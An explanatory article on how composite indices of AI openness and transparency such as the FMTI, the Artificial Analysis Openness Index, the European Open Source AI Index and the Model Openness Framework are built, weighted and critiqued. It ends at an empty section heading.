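# Building Valid Composite Indices of AI Openness and Transparency

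## What an AI openness or transparency index is

An AI openness or transparency index is a published rating of AI models, or of the companies that develop them, based on how much the public can learn about them and do with them. Its compilers write a list of questions, such as whether the developer has released the model for download or named the sources of its training data. They score every model or company on each question and usually add the scores into one number, which determines the ranking. University groups, a software foundation and a commercial testing firm have published such ratings since 2023.

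Transparency is public access to information about a model or its developer, while openness is public access to the model's parts, with permission to use them. A company can describe a model in detail without letting anyone download it, or release a model publicly without explaining how it was made. A reader therefore learns little from the word "open" alone. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases. None came with the account of its training data that the Open Source Initiative, the body behind the standard definition of open-source software, requires of open-source AI. Calling a model open while withholding parts that openness should include is known as open-washing, and people build these indices partly to catch it.

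### From indicators to one score

An AI openness or transparency index is a composite index, a single score that combines several indicators of one concept. The concept is called the construct, each indicator is one scored question, and indicators on a common theme, such as training data, form a dimension. The standard manual is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

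Suppose someone wants to rate two language models on three indicators: whether the public can download the model (0 for no, 1 for yes), what percentage of the training data the developer has published (0 to 100), and how good the documentation is (0 to 3 points). Because the scales differ, the rater first normalises the scores, which means converting them to a common scale, here 0 to 1. The public can download model A, but its developer has published none of the training data and its documentation earns 1 point, so its normalised scores are 1, 0 and 0.33. The public cannot download model B, but its developer has published 60 per cent of the training data and its documentation earns all 3 points, so its normalised scores are 0, 0.6 and 1.

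If each indicator counts for a third, A gets 0.44 and B gets 0.53, so B ranks higher. If the download question counts for half and the other two for a quarter each, A gets 0.58 and B gets 0.40, so the order reverses even though neither model has changed.

The general formula, close to the OECD's notation, is

$$S_c = \sum_{q=1}^{Q} w_q \, I_{q,c}$$

where $S_c$ is the score of model or company $c$, $I_{q,c}$ is its normalised value on indicator $q$, $Q$ is the number of indicators, and $w_q$ is the nominal weight of indicator $q$, the share of the total that the formula assigns to it. The nominal weights add up to 1. A weighted sum is one aggregation rule among several, and it lets a high value in one place make up for a low one elsewhere, as B's documentation made up for the missing download.

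The word "weight" can mean an indicator's share of the score, as in statistics, or one of the numbers inside a machine learning model.

### What a developer can release

The first part that the indices score is the model's weights, also called parameters, which are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has the weights, the software that defines the model's structure and enough computing power can run the model without asking its maker. Training data is the text, images or other material the model learned from, both in the long first stage (pre-training) and in the later stages that shape its behaviour (post-training). Code means the programs used to clean the data and to train, run and test the model. Documentation ranges from a full research paper to model cards and data cards, which are short standard descriptions of a model or a dataset. The licence sets the legal terms on which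 other people may use each of these.

A developer can release any part without the rest. White, Osborne and colleagues (2024) observe in *The Model Openness Framework* that developers hold back training data more often than any other part. They also cite a count in which about 65 per cent of the models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, had no licence. Anyone can download such a model, but it is unclear what they may do with it, so several of the indices score access and licence separately.

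### Four instruments

The Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) rates companies. Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT produced its latest edition, which Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. For each company they look at its flagship foundation model, meaning a large general-purpose model on which others build products, and at what the company has disclosed about it. They check 100 indicators and give one point or none for each. The indicators fall into three domains:

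- Upstream (34 indicators) covers what went into the model, for example the sources of licensed data or the energy that the final training run used.
- Model (30 indicators) covers the model and its release, for example its architecture, its tested risks and its terms of use.
- Downstream (36 indicators) covers what happens afterwards, for example the number of users, the ban on certain uses and how the company enforces it, or its policy on whistleblowers.

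The Foundation Model Transparency Index describes itself as a composite index. Its total score is the number of indicators satisfied, out of 100. Each indicator has a nominal weight of 1/100, so the upstream domain, which has 34 indicators, counts for 34 per cent of the total. Only one indicator concerns the release of model weights. The team publishes the score on every indicator alongside the totals, so outsiders can recompute the index in other ways.

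The Artificial Analysis Openness Index rates models. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares AI models, launched it in December 2025. Under its *Openness Index Methodology*, assessors give each model 0 to 3 points on each of six components: access to the weights, the licence on the weights, access to the training data, the licence on the data, disclosure of the training method, and the licence on the code. They score pre-training and post-training data separately and take the average. The company adds the six scores, for a maximum of 18 points, and rescales the total to 0–100. Each component therefore has a nominal weight of 1/6.

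The published scores are percentages of an 18-point total. In its launch post, Artificial Analysis (2025) ranked the OLMo models highest, with a score of 89, or 16 points. They come from Ai2, a research institute that publishes its data and code. NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B v2 scored 67, or 12 points, and no model reached 100. By the same arithmetic, a model with downloadable weights, the most permissive licence and no other disclosure gets 6 points, a score of 33. A model that outsiders can reach only through an API (an online connection to the developer's servers), with no other disclosure, gets 2 points, a score of 11. Artificial Analysis says it presumes no optimal score, since competition, safety or regulation can each be a reason to withhold something.

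The European Open Source AI Index (OSAI) also rates individual systems, but it emphasizes a system's profile across features more than its overall score. Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse founded it at Radboud University in the Netherlands, where a small team of academics and volunteers maintains it as a non-profit resource. It grew out of Opening Up ChatGPT, a table the two put online in July 2023. In their introduction to the index, Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) say that openness comes in degrees but, like press freedom and unlike temperature, has several components that have to be looked at separately. They grade each system on 15 features in three categories (availability, documentation and access). Readers can filter the database by feature or compare two models side by side, and the site also ranks the systems by openness. On 27 August 2026 the ranking included about 120 systems,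 with YuLan, from the Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence in China, first and Lumo, an assistant from Proton, last.

The Model Openness Framework (MOF) comes from the Generative AI Commons, a Linux Foundation community. White and colleagues define 16 components of a model release and sort models into three classes that build on one another. Class III, "Open Model", requires the architecture, the final weights, a technical report, evaluation results, a model card and a data card. Class II, "Open Tooling", adds the code for training, running and testing the model, and the data for the tests. Class I, "Open Science", adds the training data, the code that prepared it, a research paper and intermediate versions of the weights. Every required component needs a suitable open licence, except the training data, which may have any licence or none. Developers classify their own models using a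 web tool that issues a badge, and anyone can dispute a badge they think is wrong.

The MOF is not strictly a composite index, because it does not add up scores. White and colleagues argue that classes are more meaningful than a calculated index because a developer can see from them which parts to release next. The two approaches can give very different results. If a release's only shortfall on the Artificial Analysis rubric is a licence that forbids commercial use of the weights, it loses 3 of 18 points and still scores 83, but it does not qualify for any MOF class. Similarly, White and colleagues refuse to call the language model BLOOM open because its licence restricts what people may use it for, yet BLOOMZ, a later model built on it, ranks third in the OSAI list. These results differ because people disagree about what openness is, which no formula can settle.

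### The FMTI totals of December 2025

The FMTI offers the most data on how an index behaves. Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven of the 13 wrote their own transparency reports, and the FMTI team prepared reports on the other six from public sources. The models scored were the companies' flagships as of May 2025.

| Company | Model scored | Downloadable weights | Who wrote the report | Total (of 100) |
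|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | yes | company | 95 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | no | company | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba-1.6 | yes | company | 66 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | no | FMTI team | 46 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | no | company | 41 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | no | company | 39 |
| OpenAI | o3 | no | company | 35 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | yes | FMTI team | 32 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | yes | company | 31 |
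| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | yes | FMTI team | 26 |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | no | FMTI team | 18 |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | no | FMTI team | 14 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | no | FMTI team | 14 |

The paper gives Anthropic 43 and Meta 28 in one passage, but Anthropic 46 in another. The table uses 46 for Anthropic and 31 for Meta because these match the published mean. Its totals add up to 529, and dividing by 13 gives the 40.69 that Wan and colleagues report; with 43 and 28, the mean would be 40.23. Stanford HAI's announcement, *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), also gives Meta 31. The index is meant to be annual, but as of early December 2026 no newer edition seems to have come out, so these remain the latest totals even though the models are no longer new.

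The table supports the distinction between openness and transparency. The five companies with downloadable weights average 50 for transparency and the other eight average 35, so the two properties are somewhat correlated. But the difference is due to high scores from IBM and AI21 Labs. The other three companies with downloadable weights, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, average 30, although their open models are far better known. Writer comes second overall without releasing its weights.

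A total also doesn't show where the points came from. IBM earned all 34 upstream points, while Mistral and Midjourney earned none, so Mistral's 18 points all come from the other two domains. Midjourney and xAI both score 14, and Wan and colleagues found that they have the same result on 88 of the 100 indicators. Since their totals are equal, each must have earned 6 points on the remaining 12 indicators, so only 8 of their 14 points are shared.

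### The order of work

Composite indices were used to compare countries long before they were applied to AI. The United Nations has published its Human Development Index since 1990, and the OECD cites a review that had found more than 160 composite indices comparing countries by 2006. These indices are a useful guide because people have had decades to build, audit and criticize them, whereas the oldest of the AI instruments dates from 2023. The debate over whether to combine indicators into one number also predates the AI instruments. The OECD describes aggregators, who think a summary number captures something real and gets the attention of journalists and policymakers, and non-aggregators, who would publish only the separate indicators because they regard the choice of weights as arbitrary. The OECD does not take a side, and treats an index as a way to start a discussion. Country indices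 are an imperfect model for AI indices, because a country index may cover dozens of countries and draw on official statistics, while the FMTI covers thirteen companies, seven of which wrote the first draft of the evidence.

Out of that experience came a list of ten steps, which the OECD offers as an ideal sequence:

1. Theoretical framework: define the concept, divide it into dimensions and set the criteria for choosing indicators.
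2. Data selection: choose indicators that are sound, measurable and relevant to the concept.
3. Imputation of missing data: estimate the values that are missing, and record how reliable each estimate is.
4. Multivariate analysis: study which indicators rise and fall together, and compare the pattern with the dimensions from step 1.
5. Normalisation: bring the indicators to a common scale, and watch for extreme values.
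6. Weighting and aggregation: choose the nominal weights and the formula, and decide how far a high score in one dimension may offset a low one in another.
7. Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis: recompute the index under other defensible choices, and find out which of them move the ranks.
8. Back to the data: take the score apart again to see which indicators drive it.
9. Links to other indicators: compare the index with other measures.
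10. Visualisation: present the results clearly and accurately.

Some of these carry over to AI better than others. Normalisation is unnecessary when every indicator is already scored 0 or 1. Imputation makes little sense for a transparency index, because the index measures whether companies disclose information. A company that has published nothing about its energy use gets a zero. The nearest equivalent to missing data is a disclosure that the scorers failed to find. The OECD warns against multivariate analysis when there are few cases compared with indicators, so it is unlikely to work well on a dataset of 13 companies and 100 indicators.

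The OECD also stresses that a choice at one step can affect another. For the 2025 edition of the FMTI, for example, Wan and colleagues split an older indicator on data sources into two, one on the languages in the training data and one on the domains it covers. They describe this as a change to the indicators (step 2), but because every indicator is worth one point, it also changed the weights. A topic that used to count for one point in a hundred now counts for two.

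## Deciding what to measure and for whom

The OECD's first step is to define the concept, and in AI a company can easily do well on one of the two obvious candidates, openness and transparency, and badly on the other. On the 2025 FMTI, Writer, which sells language models to businesses, scored 72 with closed weights, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba scored 26 to 32 with open ones. Writer satisfied every indicator on computing power and usage data, and it disclosed that its model had cost roughly 7 to 8 million dollars to build. DeepSeek got no points for usage, impact, monitoring after release or protections for people who build on the model. Writer's disclosures are more useful to someone who wants to know how a company made its model, but someone who wants to run a model on their own machines needs open weights.

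The two properties tend to go together, though how closely has varied. In the first edition, *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the three companies with open weights earned 53 per cent of the upstream points on average, against 9 per cent for the other seven. In the next, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024), the median open developer scored only 5.5 points out of 100 more than the median closed one. The lowest scorer in 2024 was Adept, whose Fuyu-8B had open weights, so Wan and colleagues are mistaken when they write that the lowest scorer in each of the three editions kept its weights closed.

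An index can still count both properties, but its compilers should explain why. Nathan Lambert, SE Gyges, Stella Biderman and Aviya Skowron gave a good reason in their October 2023 critique of the first FMTI, published on the blog of EleutherAI, a group that builds open language models. They argue that without the weights and the training data, outsiders have to take many of a developer's claims on trust. If so, the release of weights belongs in a transparency index because it lets people check the developer's other disclosures.

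A company that hosts its model can count its users, but a company that lets people download the model may never learn who runs it or why. Releasing a model for download can therefore raise the openness part of a score and lower the transparency part, and the total will not show this tradeoff. The existing indices all mix openness and transparency a little. The FMTI has an indicator for open weights, and one of the six components of the Artificial Analysis Openness Index is disclosure of the training method, which is information about a model rather than a part of it. The checking argument would justify including both. It would also count against some FMTI indicators, such as whether a company publishes a roadmap of future models, since a roadmap doesn't help anyone verify anything about the current one.

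Indices also tend to mix in a third concept, responsibility. Bommasani and colleagues give an example from the 2023 rules, under which a developer that discloses paying its data workers one cent an hour gets the point for wages, while one that pays 20 dollars an hour without disclosing it does not. That is the right result for a transparency index, even if it looks odd. But some of the 2025 indicators ask about conduct, such as whether the developer operates a public bug bounty (rewards for people who report flaws) or has a body that reviews models before deployment. Under the 2023 rules, a developer that disclosed that it did not do something generally got the point anyway, which kept the index a measure of disclosure. A reader who sees only the 2025 wording would expect that developer to score zero.

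### What counts as open

Openness on its own still has several rival definitions. The Open Source Initiative's Open Source AI Definition, published in October 2024, is pass/fail. A system qualifies only if anyone may use it for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. The developer must provide the weights, the code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The data itself may stay private. A pass/fail definition is useful when a decision depends on whether a system counts as open, such as whether it qualifies for a legal exemption. But a release that lacks only its training code gets the same result as a model that the developer has never made available for download.

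Irene Solaiman, a researcher of AI release policy, proposed a gradient instead. As Bommasani and colleagues describe it, it has six levels:

1. The model stays inside the company.
2. The company releases it gradually, starting with selected testers.
3. The public can use it through a website or app.
4. Programmers can send it requests through an API.
5. Anyone can download the weights.
6. Anyone can download the weights and the training data.

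In 2023 the FMTI team placed one of its ten models at the first level, six at the fourth, one (Llama 2) at the fifth and two at the last. A single scale like this is easy to read, but it assumes that developers release things in a fixed order. A company that published its training data but withheld its weights would fit none of the levels. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse avoid this problem by grading each feature of a release separately, which gives each system a profile instead of a single position. But two profiles often have no natural order, so anyone who wants a ranking has to decide how much each feature counts.

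Both approaches describe the release. One can also define openness by what people can do with it. Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, asked what an AI system would need to qualify as a digital public good, a status that an international alliance grants to open software, data and content that serve development goals. In the foreword, Tshilidzi Marwala, the rector of the United Nations University, says that a system can have an open licence and still be out of reach for most people, because the data, computing power and expertise needed to run it are concentrated elsewhere. No AI system has yet received the status. The report treats openness as a matter of degree and recommends the Model Openness Framework for assessing it, although the status itself is either granted or not. A graded measure can therefore be used for a pass/fail decision if someone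 sets a threshold.

A model with downloadable weights, a fully permissive licence and no other disclosure fails the Open Source AI Definition, reaches the fifth of Solaiman's six levels, and scores 33 out of 100 on the Artificial Analysis rubric. It is very usable for a laboratory with its own servers but practically unusable for a school without any. These assessments differ because each measures a different thing under the name "openness", not because any of them is a measurement error.

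Openness has an even wider range of meanings outside computing. Paris, Moon and Guo (2025), in *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI*, used topic modelling (software that groups texts by the words they share) to find ideas of openness across disciplines, and analysed 98 concepts. They argue that the debate about AI has borrowed too much from open-source software, and their taxonomy covers actions and ethical objectives as well as the properties of a system. The openness indices mostly score properties, such as whether a file is available and under what licence. Giving outsiders a say in how a model is built is also a kind of openness, but an index of files and licences will miss it. This isn't necessarily a fault, but a compiler who means "availability of components" would do better to write that than "openness".

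### Is the score a definition or a measurement?

The indicators a compiler lists can relate to the chosen concept in two quite different ways, and the difference determines which statistical tests make sense later.

In a reflective index, the indicators are all effects of one underlying trait. A questionnaire on anxiety works like this: an anxious person sleeps badly, worries and has a fast pulse, and each answer is an imperfect sign of the same condition. In symbols,

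$$x_q = \lambda_q T + e_q$$

where $x_q$ is the result on indicator $q$, $T$ is the trait, $\lambda_q$ is how strongly the indicator responds to it, and $e_q$ is everything else that affects that indicator. If the $e_q$ are unrelated to one another and to the trait, the covariance of any two indicators is $\lambda_q \lambda_r \operatorname{Var}(T)$. Indicators that respond to the trait in the same direction must therefore correlate.

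In a formative index, by contrast, the indicators together make up the concept, so the weighted sum introduced earlier defines it. The Human Development Index, for example, combines life expectancy, education and income. This definition doesn't require the indicators to correlate, so a country where people live long on low incomes isn't evidence against the index.

Cronbach's alpha, a standard statistic for how closely the answers to a set of questions correlate, and factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden traits behind many indicators, are tests of a reflective index. A low alpha is a problem in such an index, and a compiler may drop an indicator that doesn't correlate with the others. In a formative index, a low alpha means little, and dropping an uncorrelated indicator removes part of the concept, possibly a part that no other indicator covers. A very high correlation between indicators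 is more worrying, because the index may be counting one fact twice. Weights also matter more in a formative index, because they are part of the definition. In a reflective index, every indicator is a noisy copy of the same trait, so moderate changes in the weights barely alter the ranking.

The FMTI is formative by design. Bommasani and colleagues define transparency through its 100 indicators, which they say "comprehensively codify" what it means for a developer to be transparent. Yet Wan and colleagues partly treat the 2025 totals as a sign of an attitude inside each company when they write that companies' practices mostly reflect "the priority placed on transparency".

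The published data partly support each reading. IBM scores high nearly everywhere and xAI scores low nearly everywhere, as we would expect if the scores reflected a single trait. The companies between them are less consistent. AI21 Labs satisfied 11 of the 12 indicators on how it acquired its data but none of the five on what the data consists of. OpenAI satisfied all five on protections for downstream users but none of the nine on computing power. A general willingness to disclose would not easily produce such gaps, but particular interests might, such as fear of copyright suits or a wish to hide the scale of a training run. Thirteen companies are too few to settle the question statistically. It is safer to treat the FMTI total as a count of disclosures and any claim about a company's attitude as a separate hypothesis.

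### Who needs to know what

If the indicators define the concept, the compiler needs a principle for choosing them, and the obvious one is purpose. In the EleutherAI critique, Lambert, Gyges, Biderman and Skowron complain that the FMTI quantifies transparency without regard to what it is good for, when transparency matters mainly as a means to other things, such as accountability. The complaint is a little unfair, because the FMTI team names public accountability, science and governance as its aims. But these aims are broad, and people who pursue them need different facts. For some of the disclosures that Wan and colleagues counted, the table shows which reader would want them most.

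| Reader | Question | Companies that answer it (of 13) |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher replicating a model | Can outsiders download the weights? | 5 |
| Researcher replicating a model | Is there code for training and running the model? | 1 |
| Researcher replicating a model | Can outsiders repeat the tests of its capabilities? | 2 |
| Business customer | Is there a log of changes to the model? | 13 |
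| Business customer | How well do the safeguards work? | 3 |
| Regulator | How much computing power did the final training run use? | 2 |
| Regulator | What did risk tests before release find? | 4 |
| Regulator | What level of risk would the company consider unacceptable? | 7 |
| Copyright holder | From whom did the company license data? | 1 |

Copyright holders have little use for a model's weights, and researchers have little use for the change log of a paid service. Their interests sometimes conflict. In the 2024 edition of the FMTI, the German company Aleph Alpha said it could not give outsiders its training data because German copyright law required it to delete the data after use. A rule that protects authors thus made the model harder to replicate, and the FMTI scored this only as missing access to data.

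The FMTI, which is meant to serve all audiences, gave OpenAI and DeepSeek nearly equal scores in 2025, 35 and 32, although they satisfy very different indicators. DeepSeek satisfies 8 of the 18 indicators on training data properties, computing power and basic model information, while OpenAI satisfies none. OpenAI satisfies 12 of the 15 indicators on risks and protections against them, while DeepSeek satisfies 2. An index for researchers would therefore put DeepSeek well ahead, and an index for safety regulators would put OpenAI well ahead.

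The audience also determines which disclosures should count. The FMTI counts only public disclosures, but a regulator can demand documents, and a large customer can ask for them in a contract negotiation. Bommasani and colleagues report that some companies said they tell their customers much more than they tell the public, and note that the EU's AI Act provides separately for disclosure to governments and to business clients. A low FMTI score therefore means that the public has been told little, but a bank that buys the model may have been told more. An index for banks would need a different way of collecting evidence.

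Even so, the current indicators suit some business models better than others. The three highest scorers in 2025, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, and the four companies that do so average more than twice the score of those that serve both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that a business that builds on a model takes on its risks and so asks for assurances about data and testing, which gives the developer a reason to publish them. That is plausible, but four companies are too few to confirm it. IBM's high score raises the group's average, and the fourth company, Amazon, scored 39.

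### Model, service or company

The dispute over the first FMTI was largely about the unit of analysis, the thing that receives the score. Lambert and three co-authors argued that the index is presented as measuring the transparency of foundation models but measures how well a company documents a commercial product. They distinguish a model, which people make once, describe in a paper and release under a licence, from a hosted service, which a company maintains under terms of service it can change. A hosted service may also run several models along with other software.

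The critics' main example was BLOOMZ, which the FMTI team had scored as Hugging Face's flagship model. It came from BigScience, an open research collaboration, and only 4 of its paper's 19 authors were affiliated with Hugging Face. The critics count more than ten questions that cannot apply to BLOOMZ or to any research model with a permissive licence. Some concern how the developer justifies action against a user who breaks the rules, and how that user can appeal. Others cover how many people the model affects and in which industries, which the critics say the makers of a downloadable model could find out only by spying on users. An earlier version of the critique, *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (Lambert, 2023), also objects to questions about the wages and location of data workers. A small group of named people did that work for BLOOMZ, so answering would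 have meant publishing their own salaries. GPT-4, meanwhile, earned half the points for methods and basic model information, although OpenAI had disclosed almost nothing about how it made the model.

The critics acknowledge that they had a stake in the matter, because they had worked on BLOOMZ or belonged to institutions that had. But their stake does not affect whether the distinction between a model and a service is sound.

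The FMTI team says it always meant to score companies. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), the original preprint, describes the index as one that "scores foundation model developers". In the published version, Bommasani and colleagues explain that they wanted established companies because these can be followed for years, and that BLOOMZ represented Hugging Face as a company. When a question doesn't apply, an open developer can still be fully transparent, and earn the point, by stating what it does and does not monitor. The critics find it unreasonable to take points from researchers for not denying in advance everything that someone might later ask about.

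The 2024 edition kept the same 100 questions but had developers fill in reports. The highest score, 85, went to StarCoder, a model from another open collaboration, BigCode, which the team scored jointly with its two corporate backers, Hugging Face and ServiceNow. StarCoder earned all 32 upstream points. An open project could therefore do very well on the FMTI's questions when developers answered them, which suggests that much of BLOOMZ's difficulty came from how the team had gathered the evidence. This result does not fully answer the objection, however, because no developer of any kind scored on four of the questions about impact, and several companies asked the team to mark indicators as "not applicable" to their line of business. Bommasani and colleagues replied that scoring each indicator as 0 or 1 did not allow this.

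They could have allowed for inapplicable questions by dividing a developer's points by the number of questions that applied to it. A developer with 50 points and ten inapplicable questions would then get 50 out of 90, or 56 per cent. But every company would have a reason to argue that the questions it scored badly on did not apply, and two scores of 56 might rest on different sets of questions. Refusing to adjust the scores is defensible for an index whose main appeal is comparison.

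In 2025, Wan and colleagues dealt with the problem mostly by limiting the index to companies. They argued that non-profit and academic groups naturally behave differently from firms that seek profit, and described the focus on companies as the index's distinctive role. They added indicators on the organisation chart, the roadmap and internal oversight. They also relaxed some questions, so a developer that lacks a fact because a supplier holds it, such as the energy use of a rented data centre, can now earn the point by saying so and naming the supplier. Several usage questions now cover only the channels for which the developer has data.

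This settles whom the ranking is about and confirms much of the critics' description. An index with indicators for whistleblower policies and organisation charts does measure how well a company documents itself, which is fine as long as readers know it. But the index still has "foundation model" in its name, and each company's score still depends on one model. In 2024 each company chose its own flagship, and the team acknowledged that a company might pick its most transparent model to get a better score. In 2025 the participating companies chose in consultation with the team. Mistral was scored on quite different kinds of release in the two editions, first Mistral 7B, which anyone could download, and then Mistral Medium 3, which the public could not.

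One drawback of the exclusion is that the FMTI omits Ai2, a non-profit whose OLMo models led the Artificial Analysis ranking when the ranking launched. The index shows that IBM discloses far more than its commercial rivals, but readers can't use it to tell whether IBM discloses more than Ai2.

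## Choosing indicators and writing the scoring rules

Once the compilers of an index have decided what to measure, they need questions that a scorer can answer. The OECD advises them to set criteria before choosing the questions, and to start from what they want to measure instead of from the available data. It gives less guidance on what the criteria should be, and lists this among the subjects that a later edition of its handbook should cover in more detail.

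It makes sense to ask five questions about each candidate indicator for an AI index. Is it part of the concept being measured? Can outsiders see the answer? Does it apply to everyone the index scores? Do their answers differ? Does another indicator already cover the same fact?

Whether an indicator belongs to the concept can depend on its scoring rule. Wan and colleagues scored the FMTI's bug bounty indicator on disclosure. They gave the point to OpenAI, which describes its programme in detail, and withheld it from Anthropic, which had not disclosed key terms of its own. Scored this way, the indicator belongs in a transparency index, even though it sounds like a measure of conduct.

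Outsiders can check whether a model has open weights by trying to download it. Another FMTI indicator covers how a company organises the people who build and deploy the model, which is much harder for outsiders to find out. Only AI21 Labs, IBM and Writer earned that point, and all three wrote their own reports. For 59 per cent of upstream indicators, only companies that wrote their own reports earned points, compared with 17 per cent of model indicators and 22 per cent of downstream indicators. Such indicators can reveal new facts, but they also measure whether a company was willing to take part.

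An indicator can also fit some companies better than others. One FMTI indicator is whether the developer coordinates with government bodies on evaluating the model after release. Alibaba and DeepSeek failed all seven indicators on monitoring after release, including this one. Wan and colleagues concede that Chinese companies may work with their government in other ways, and that the research team, based entirely in the United States, may have built American or Western assumptions into some indicators.

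We can measure how well a yes/no indicator separates companies by counting the pairs in which only one company satisfies it. If $k$ of $n$ companies satisfy the indicator, it separates $k(n-k)$ pairs. Thirteen companies make 78 pairs, and open weights, which five companies satisfy, separates 5 × 8 = 40 of them. The indicator on sources of licensed data, which only IBM satisfies, separates 12, and an indicator that all 13 satisfy separates none.

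If two indicators cover the same fact, that fact gets the weight of both. The OECD suggests looking for high correlations but not relying on them. In one European index, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88, yet one could reasonably count them separately. In the FMTI, IBM and Writer satisfy six indicators that none of the other 11 companies satisfy: computing power for the final training run, computing power including experiments, energy use, water use, total cost, and the computing needed to run the finished model. Energy use depends heavily on computing power, so there is probably some double counting, but cost and water use are clearly different facts, and a pattern among 13 companies is weak evidence.

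A better check is whether a developer could pass one indicator and fail the other. On the Artificial Analysis rubric, a model with closed weights automatically gets 0 for the licence on its weights, so its developer loses points on two components for a single decision.

### Indicators that everyone or no one passes

In the 2025 FMTI, all 13 companies earned the points for a change log, terms of use, and descriptions of who may use the model and what they may use it for. None earned the point for train-test overlap, the share of the test material that was already in the training data. Overlap matters because a model can do well on a test by remembering the answers. No company released the code and prompts that would let outsiders repeat the tests of its safeguards.

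Removing these six indicators would lower every total by four points, so the ranking and the point gaps between companies would stay the same. But the percentages would change. IBM would score 97 per cent on the remaining 94 indicators instead of 95, while xAI and Midjourney would score 11 per cent instead of 14.

Indicators that nearly every developer fails are worth keeping in the FMTI because it describes the state of the industry as well as ranking developers. The OECD says that indicators on which countries are all alike are "of little interest" because they cannot explain differences in performance, which is right for an index whose only purpose is to rank. The FMTI is also a formative index, so dropping train-test overlap would change what it means by transparency. In the 2024 edition, Bommasani and colleagues reported that most or all developers had stayed opaque about copyright status,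 access to data, data labour and downstream impact, and urged policymakers to consider intervening where transparency had not improved. They could not have reported this without the indicators that nearly everyone failed.

If no developer passes an indicator, the compiler should check that one could before keeping it. An indicator on train-test overlap seems passable, since a developer has its training data and can obtain most of the tests. Sometimes an indicator is too demanding, and a narrower one would do. Earlier editions of the FMTI had found that companies disclosed nothing on some topics, so in 2025 Wan and colleagues asked only for the five largest data sources of each kind, and were lenient about how companies worked out which were the largest. Even then, only IBM named its sources of licensed data, so the length of the list was evidently not the main obstacle.

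Indicators that everyone passes are harder to defend. Companies would probably publish terms of use and change logs without an index, because terms of use help them in court and change logs help their customers. A more specific indicator on the same subject may be more informative. For example, all 13 companies keep a change log, but at least six don't disclose how they number and retire versions of the model, which can leave customers unsure which version they are using. Still, there is a case for keeping one or two easy indicators, because the index would then show if a company stopped publishing something that everyone had taken for granted. Replacing an indicator also makes it harder to compare editions.

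### Disclosing something useful

A scoring rule also determines how much a company has to disclose to get the point. In 2023 and 2024, the FMTI gave a point for "any clear, but potentially incomplete, description of multiple capabilities". Wan and colleagues came to think this rewarded descriptions as broad as "text generation", which tell the reader nothing. The 2025 version requires a list of the capabilities the developer specifically optimised for during post-training. Seven companies meet this requirement. Others list what their model is good at without saying whether they trained it for those tasks.

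They also tightened the vague rule on reproducibility, and now count a test as reproducible only if the developer publishes its code and prompts. Twelve of the 13 companies publish results on their model's capabilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM publish enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. Each risk indicator is also harder to meet than the last. Nine companies disclose which risks they considered, four published the results of risk tests at release, and only IBM lets outsiders repeat them. A series of yes/no questions can capture quality fairly well, though each extra question also gives the topic more weight.

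A yes/no rule can still give the point to a less useful answer. The indicator on training hardware requires developers to disclose both the type and the amount. AI21 Labs wrote that it had used about 1,500 processors, roughly 60 per cent from Nvidia and 40 per cent from Google, and got the point. Meta named the exact chip and gave a total of 7.38 million hours of processing time, but not the number of chips, and apparently did not get the point. Meta's answer is more useful for estimating how much computing power went into the model.

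The European Open Source AI Index is more generous about training data. Blankvoort (2026), in *Assessing data transparency*, a guide to that index, distinguishes four kinds of disclosure and says whom each one mainly helps:

- A list of sources helps people who want to check whether the developer had the rights to the data.
- The exact mixture of data helps with theoretical evaluation.
- The filtering method helps people who want to replicate the model.
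- The full dataset helps open-source developers.

The index treats any one of these as satisfactory. Of the 16 possible combinations of the four, including the one in which the developer discloses nothing, 15 pass. Only one would pass if the index required all four, and Blankvoort says that developers rarely provide them all. The lenient rule avoids failing most models, but the developers of two models with the same grade may have disclosed entirely different things. Someone trying to replicate an "open-data" model may find only a list of sources. Blankvoort acknowledges this problem and tells readers to check whether the data are open enough for their own purpose. The guide adds that some datasets with an open licence contain copyrighted material, so a scorer shouldn't rely on the licence alone either.

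At the other extreme, the AI Accountability Lab, a research group, uses 242 questions to grade a single document, the summary of training content that the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish. Providers must use a template from the EU's AI Office. *Development of a Quality Assessment Framework for the AI Act's Article 53(1)(d)* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the grading method. The lab first checks whether the provider has filled in a field. It then checks whether the entry is clear, correct and consistent with the rest of the document, and whether its intended readers can find and understand it. The lab gives one grade for transparency and another for usefulness.

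Four of the 242 questions, worth 5 points each, cover the provider's name and contact details: whether the provider gives a name, whether the name identifies a particular organisation, whether there are contact details, and whether they lead somewhere more specific than the company's general address. A company that gives its full legal name and a general postal address would get full marks from a scorer who checked only for completeness, but it gets 15 out of 20 on these questions because it fails the last one.

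Asking many questions still cannot establish that an entry is true. Blankvoort and colleagues assume that entries are correct unless the document contradicts itself or evidence against them turns up later. Their approach also takes more work than the FMTI, which covers a whole company with 100 questions, and words such as "sufficiently detailed" leave a lot to the scorer's judgement. For an index that compares many companies, it is probably better to name the exact fact that each indicator requires and to give an example of a good answer. The FMTI team first did this in 2025, and IBM followed the format of the examples almost throughout. Following a set format makes answers easier to compare but may also encourage box-ticking.

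### Adding up levels

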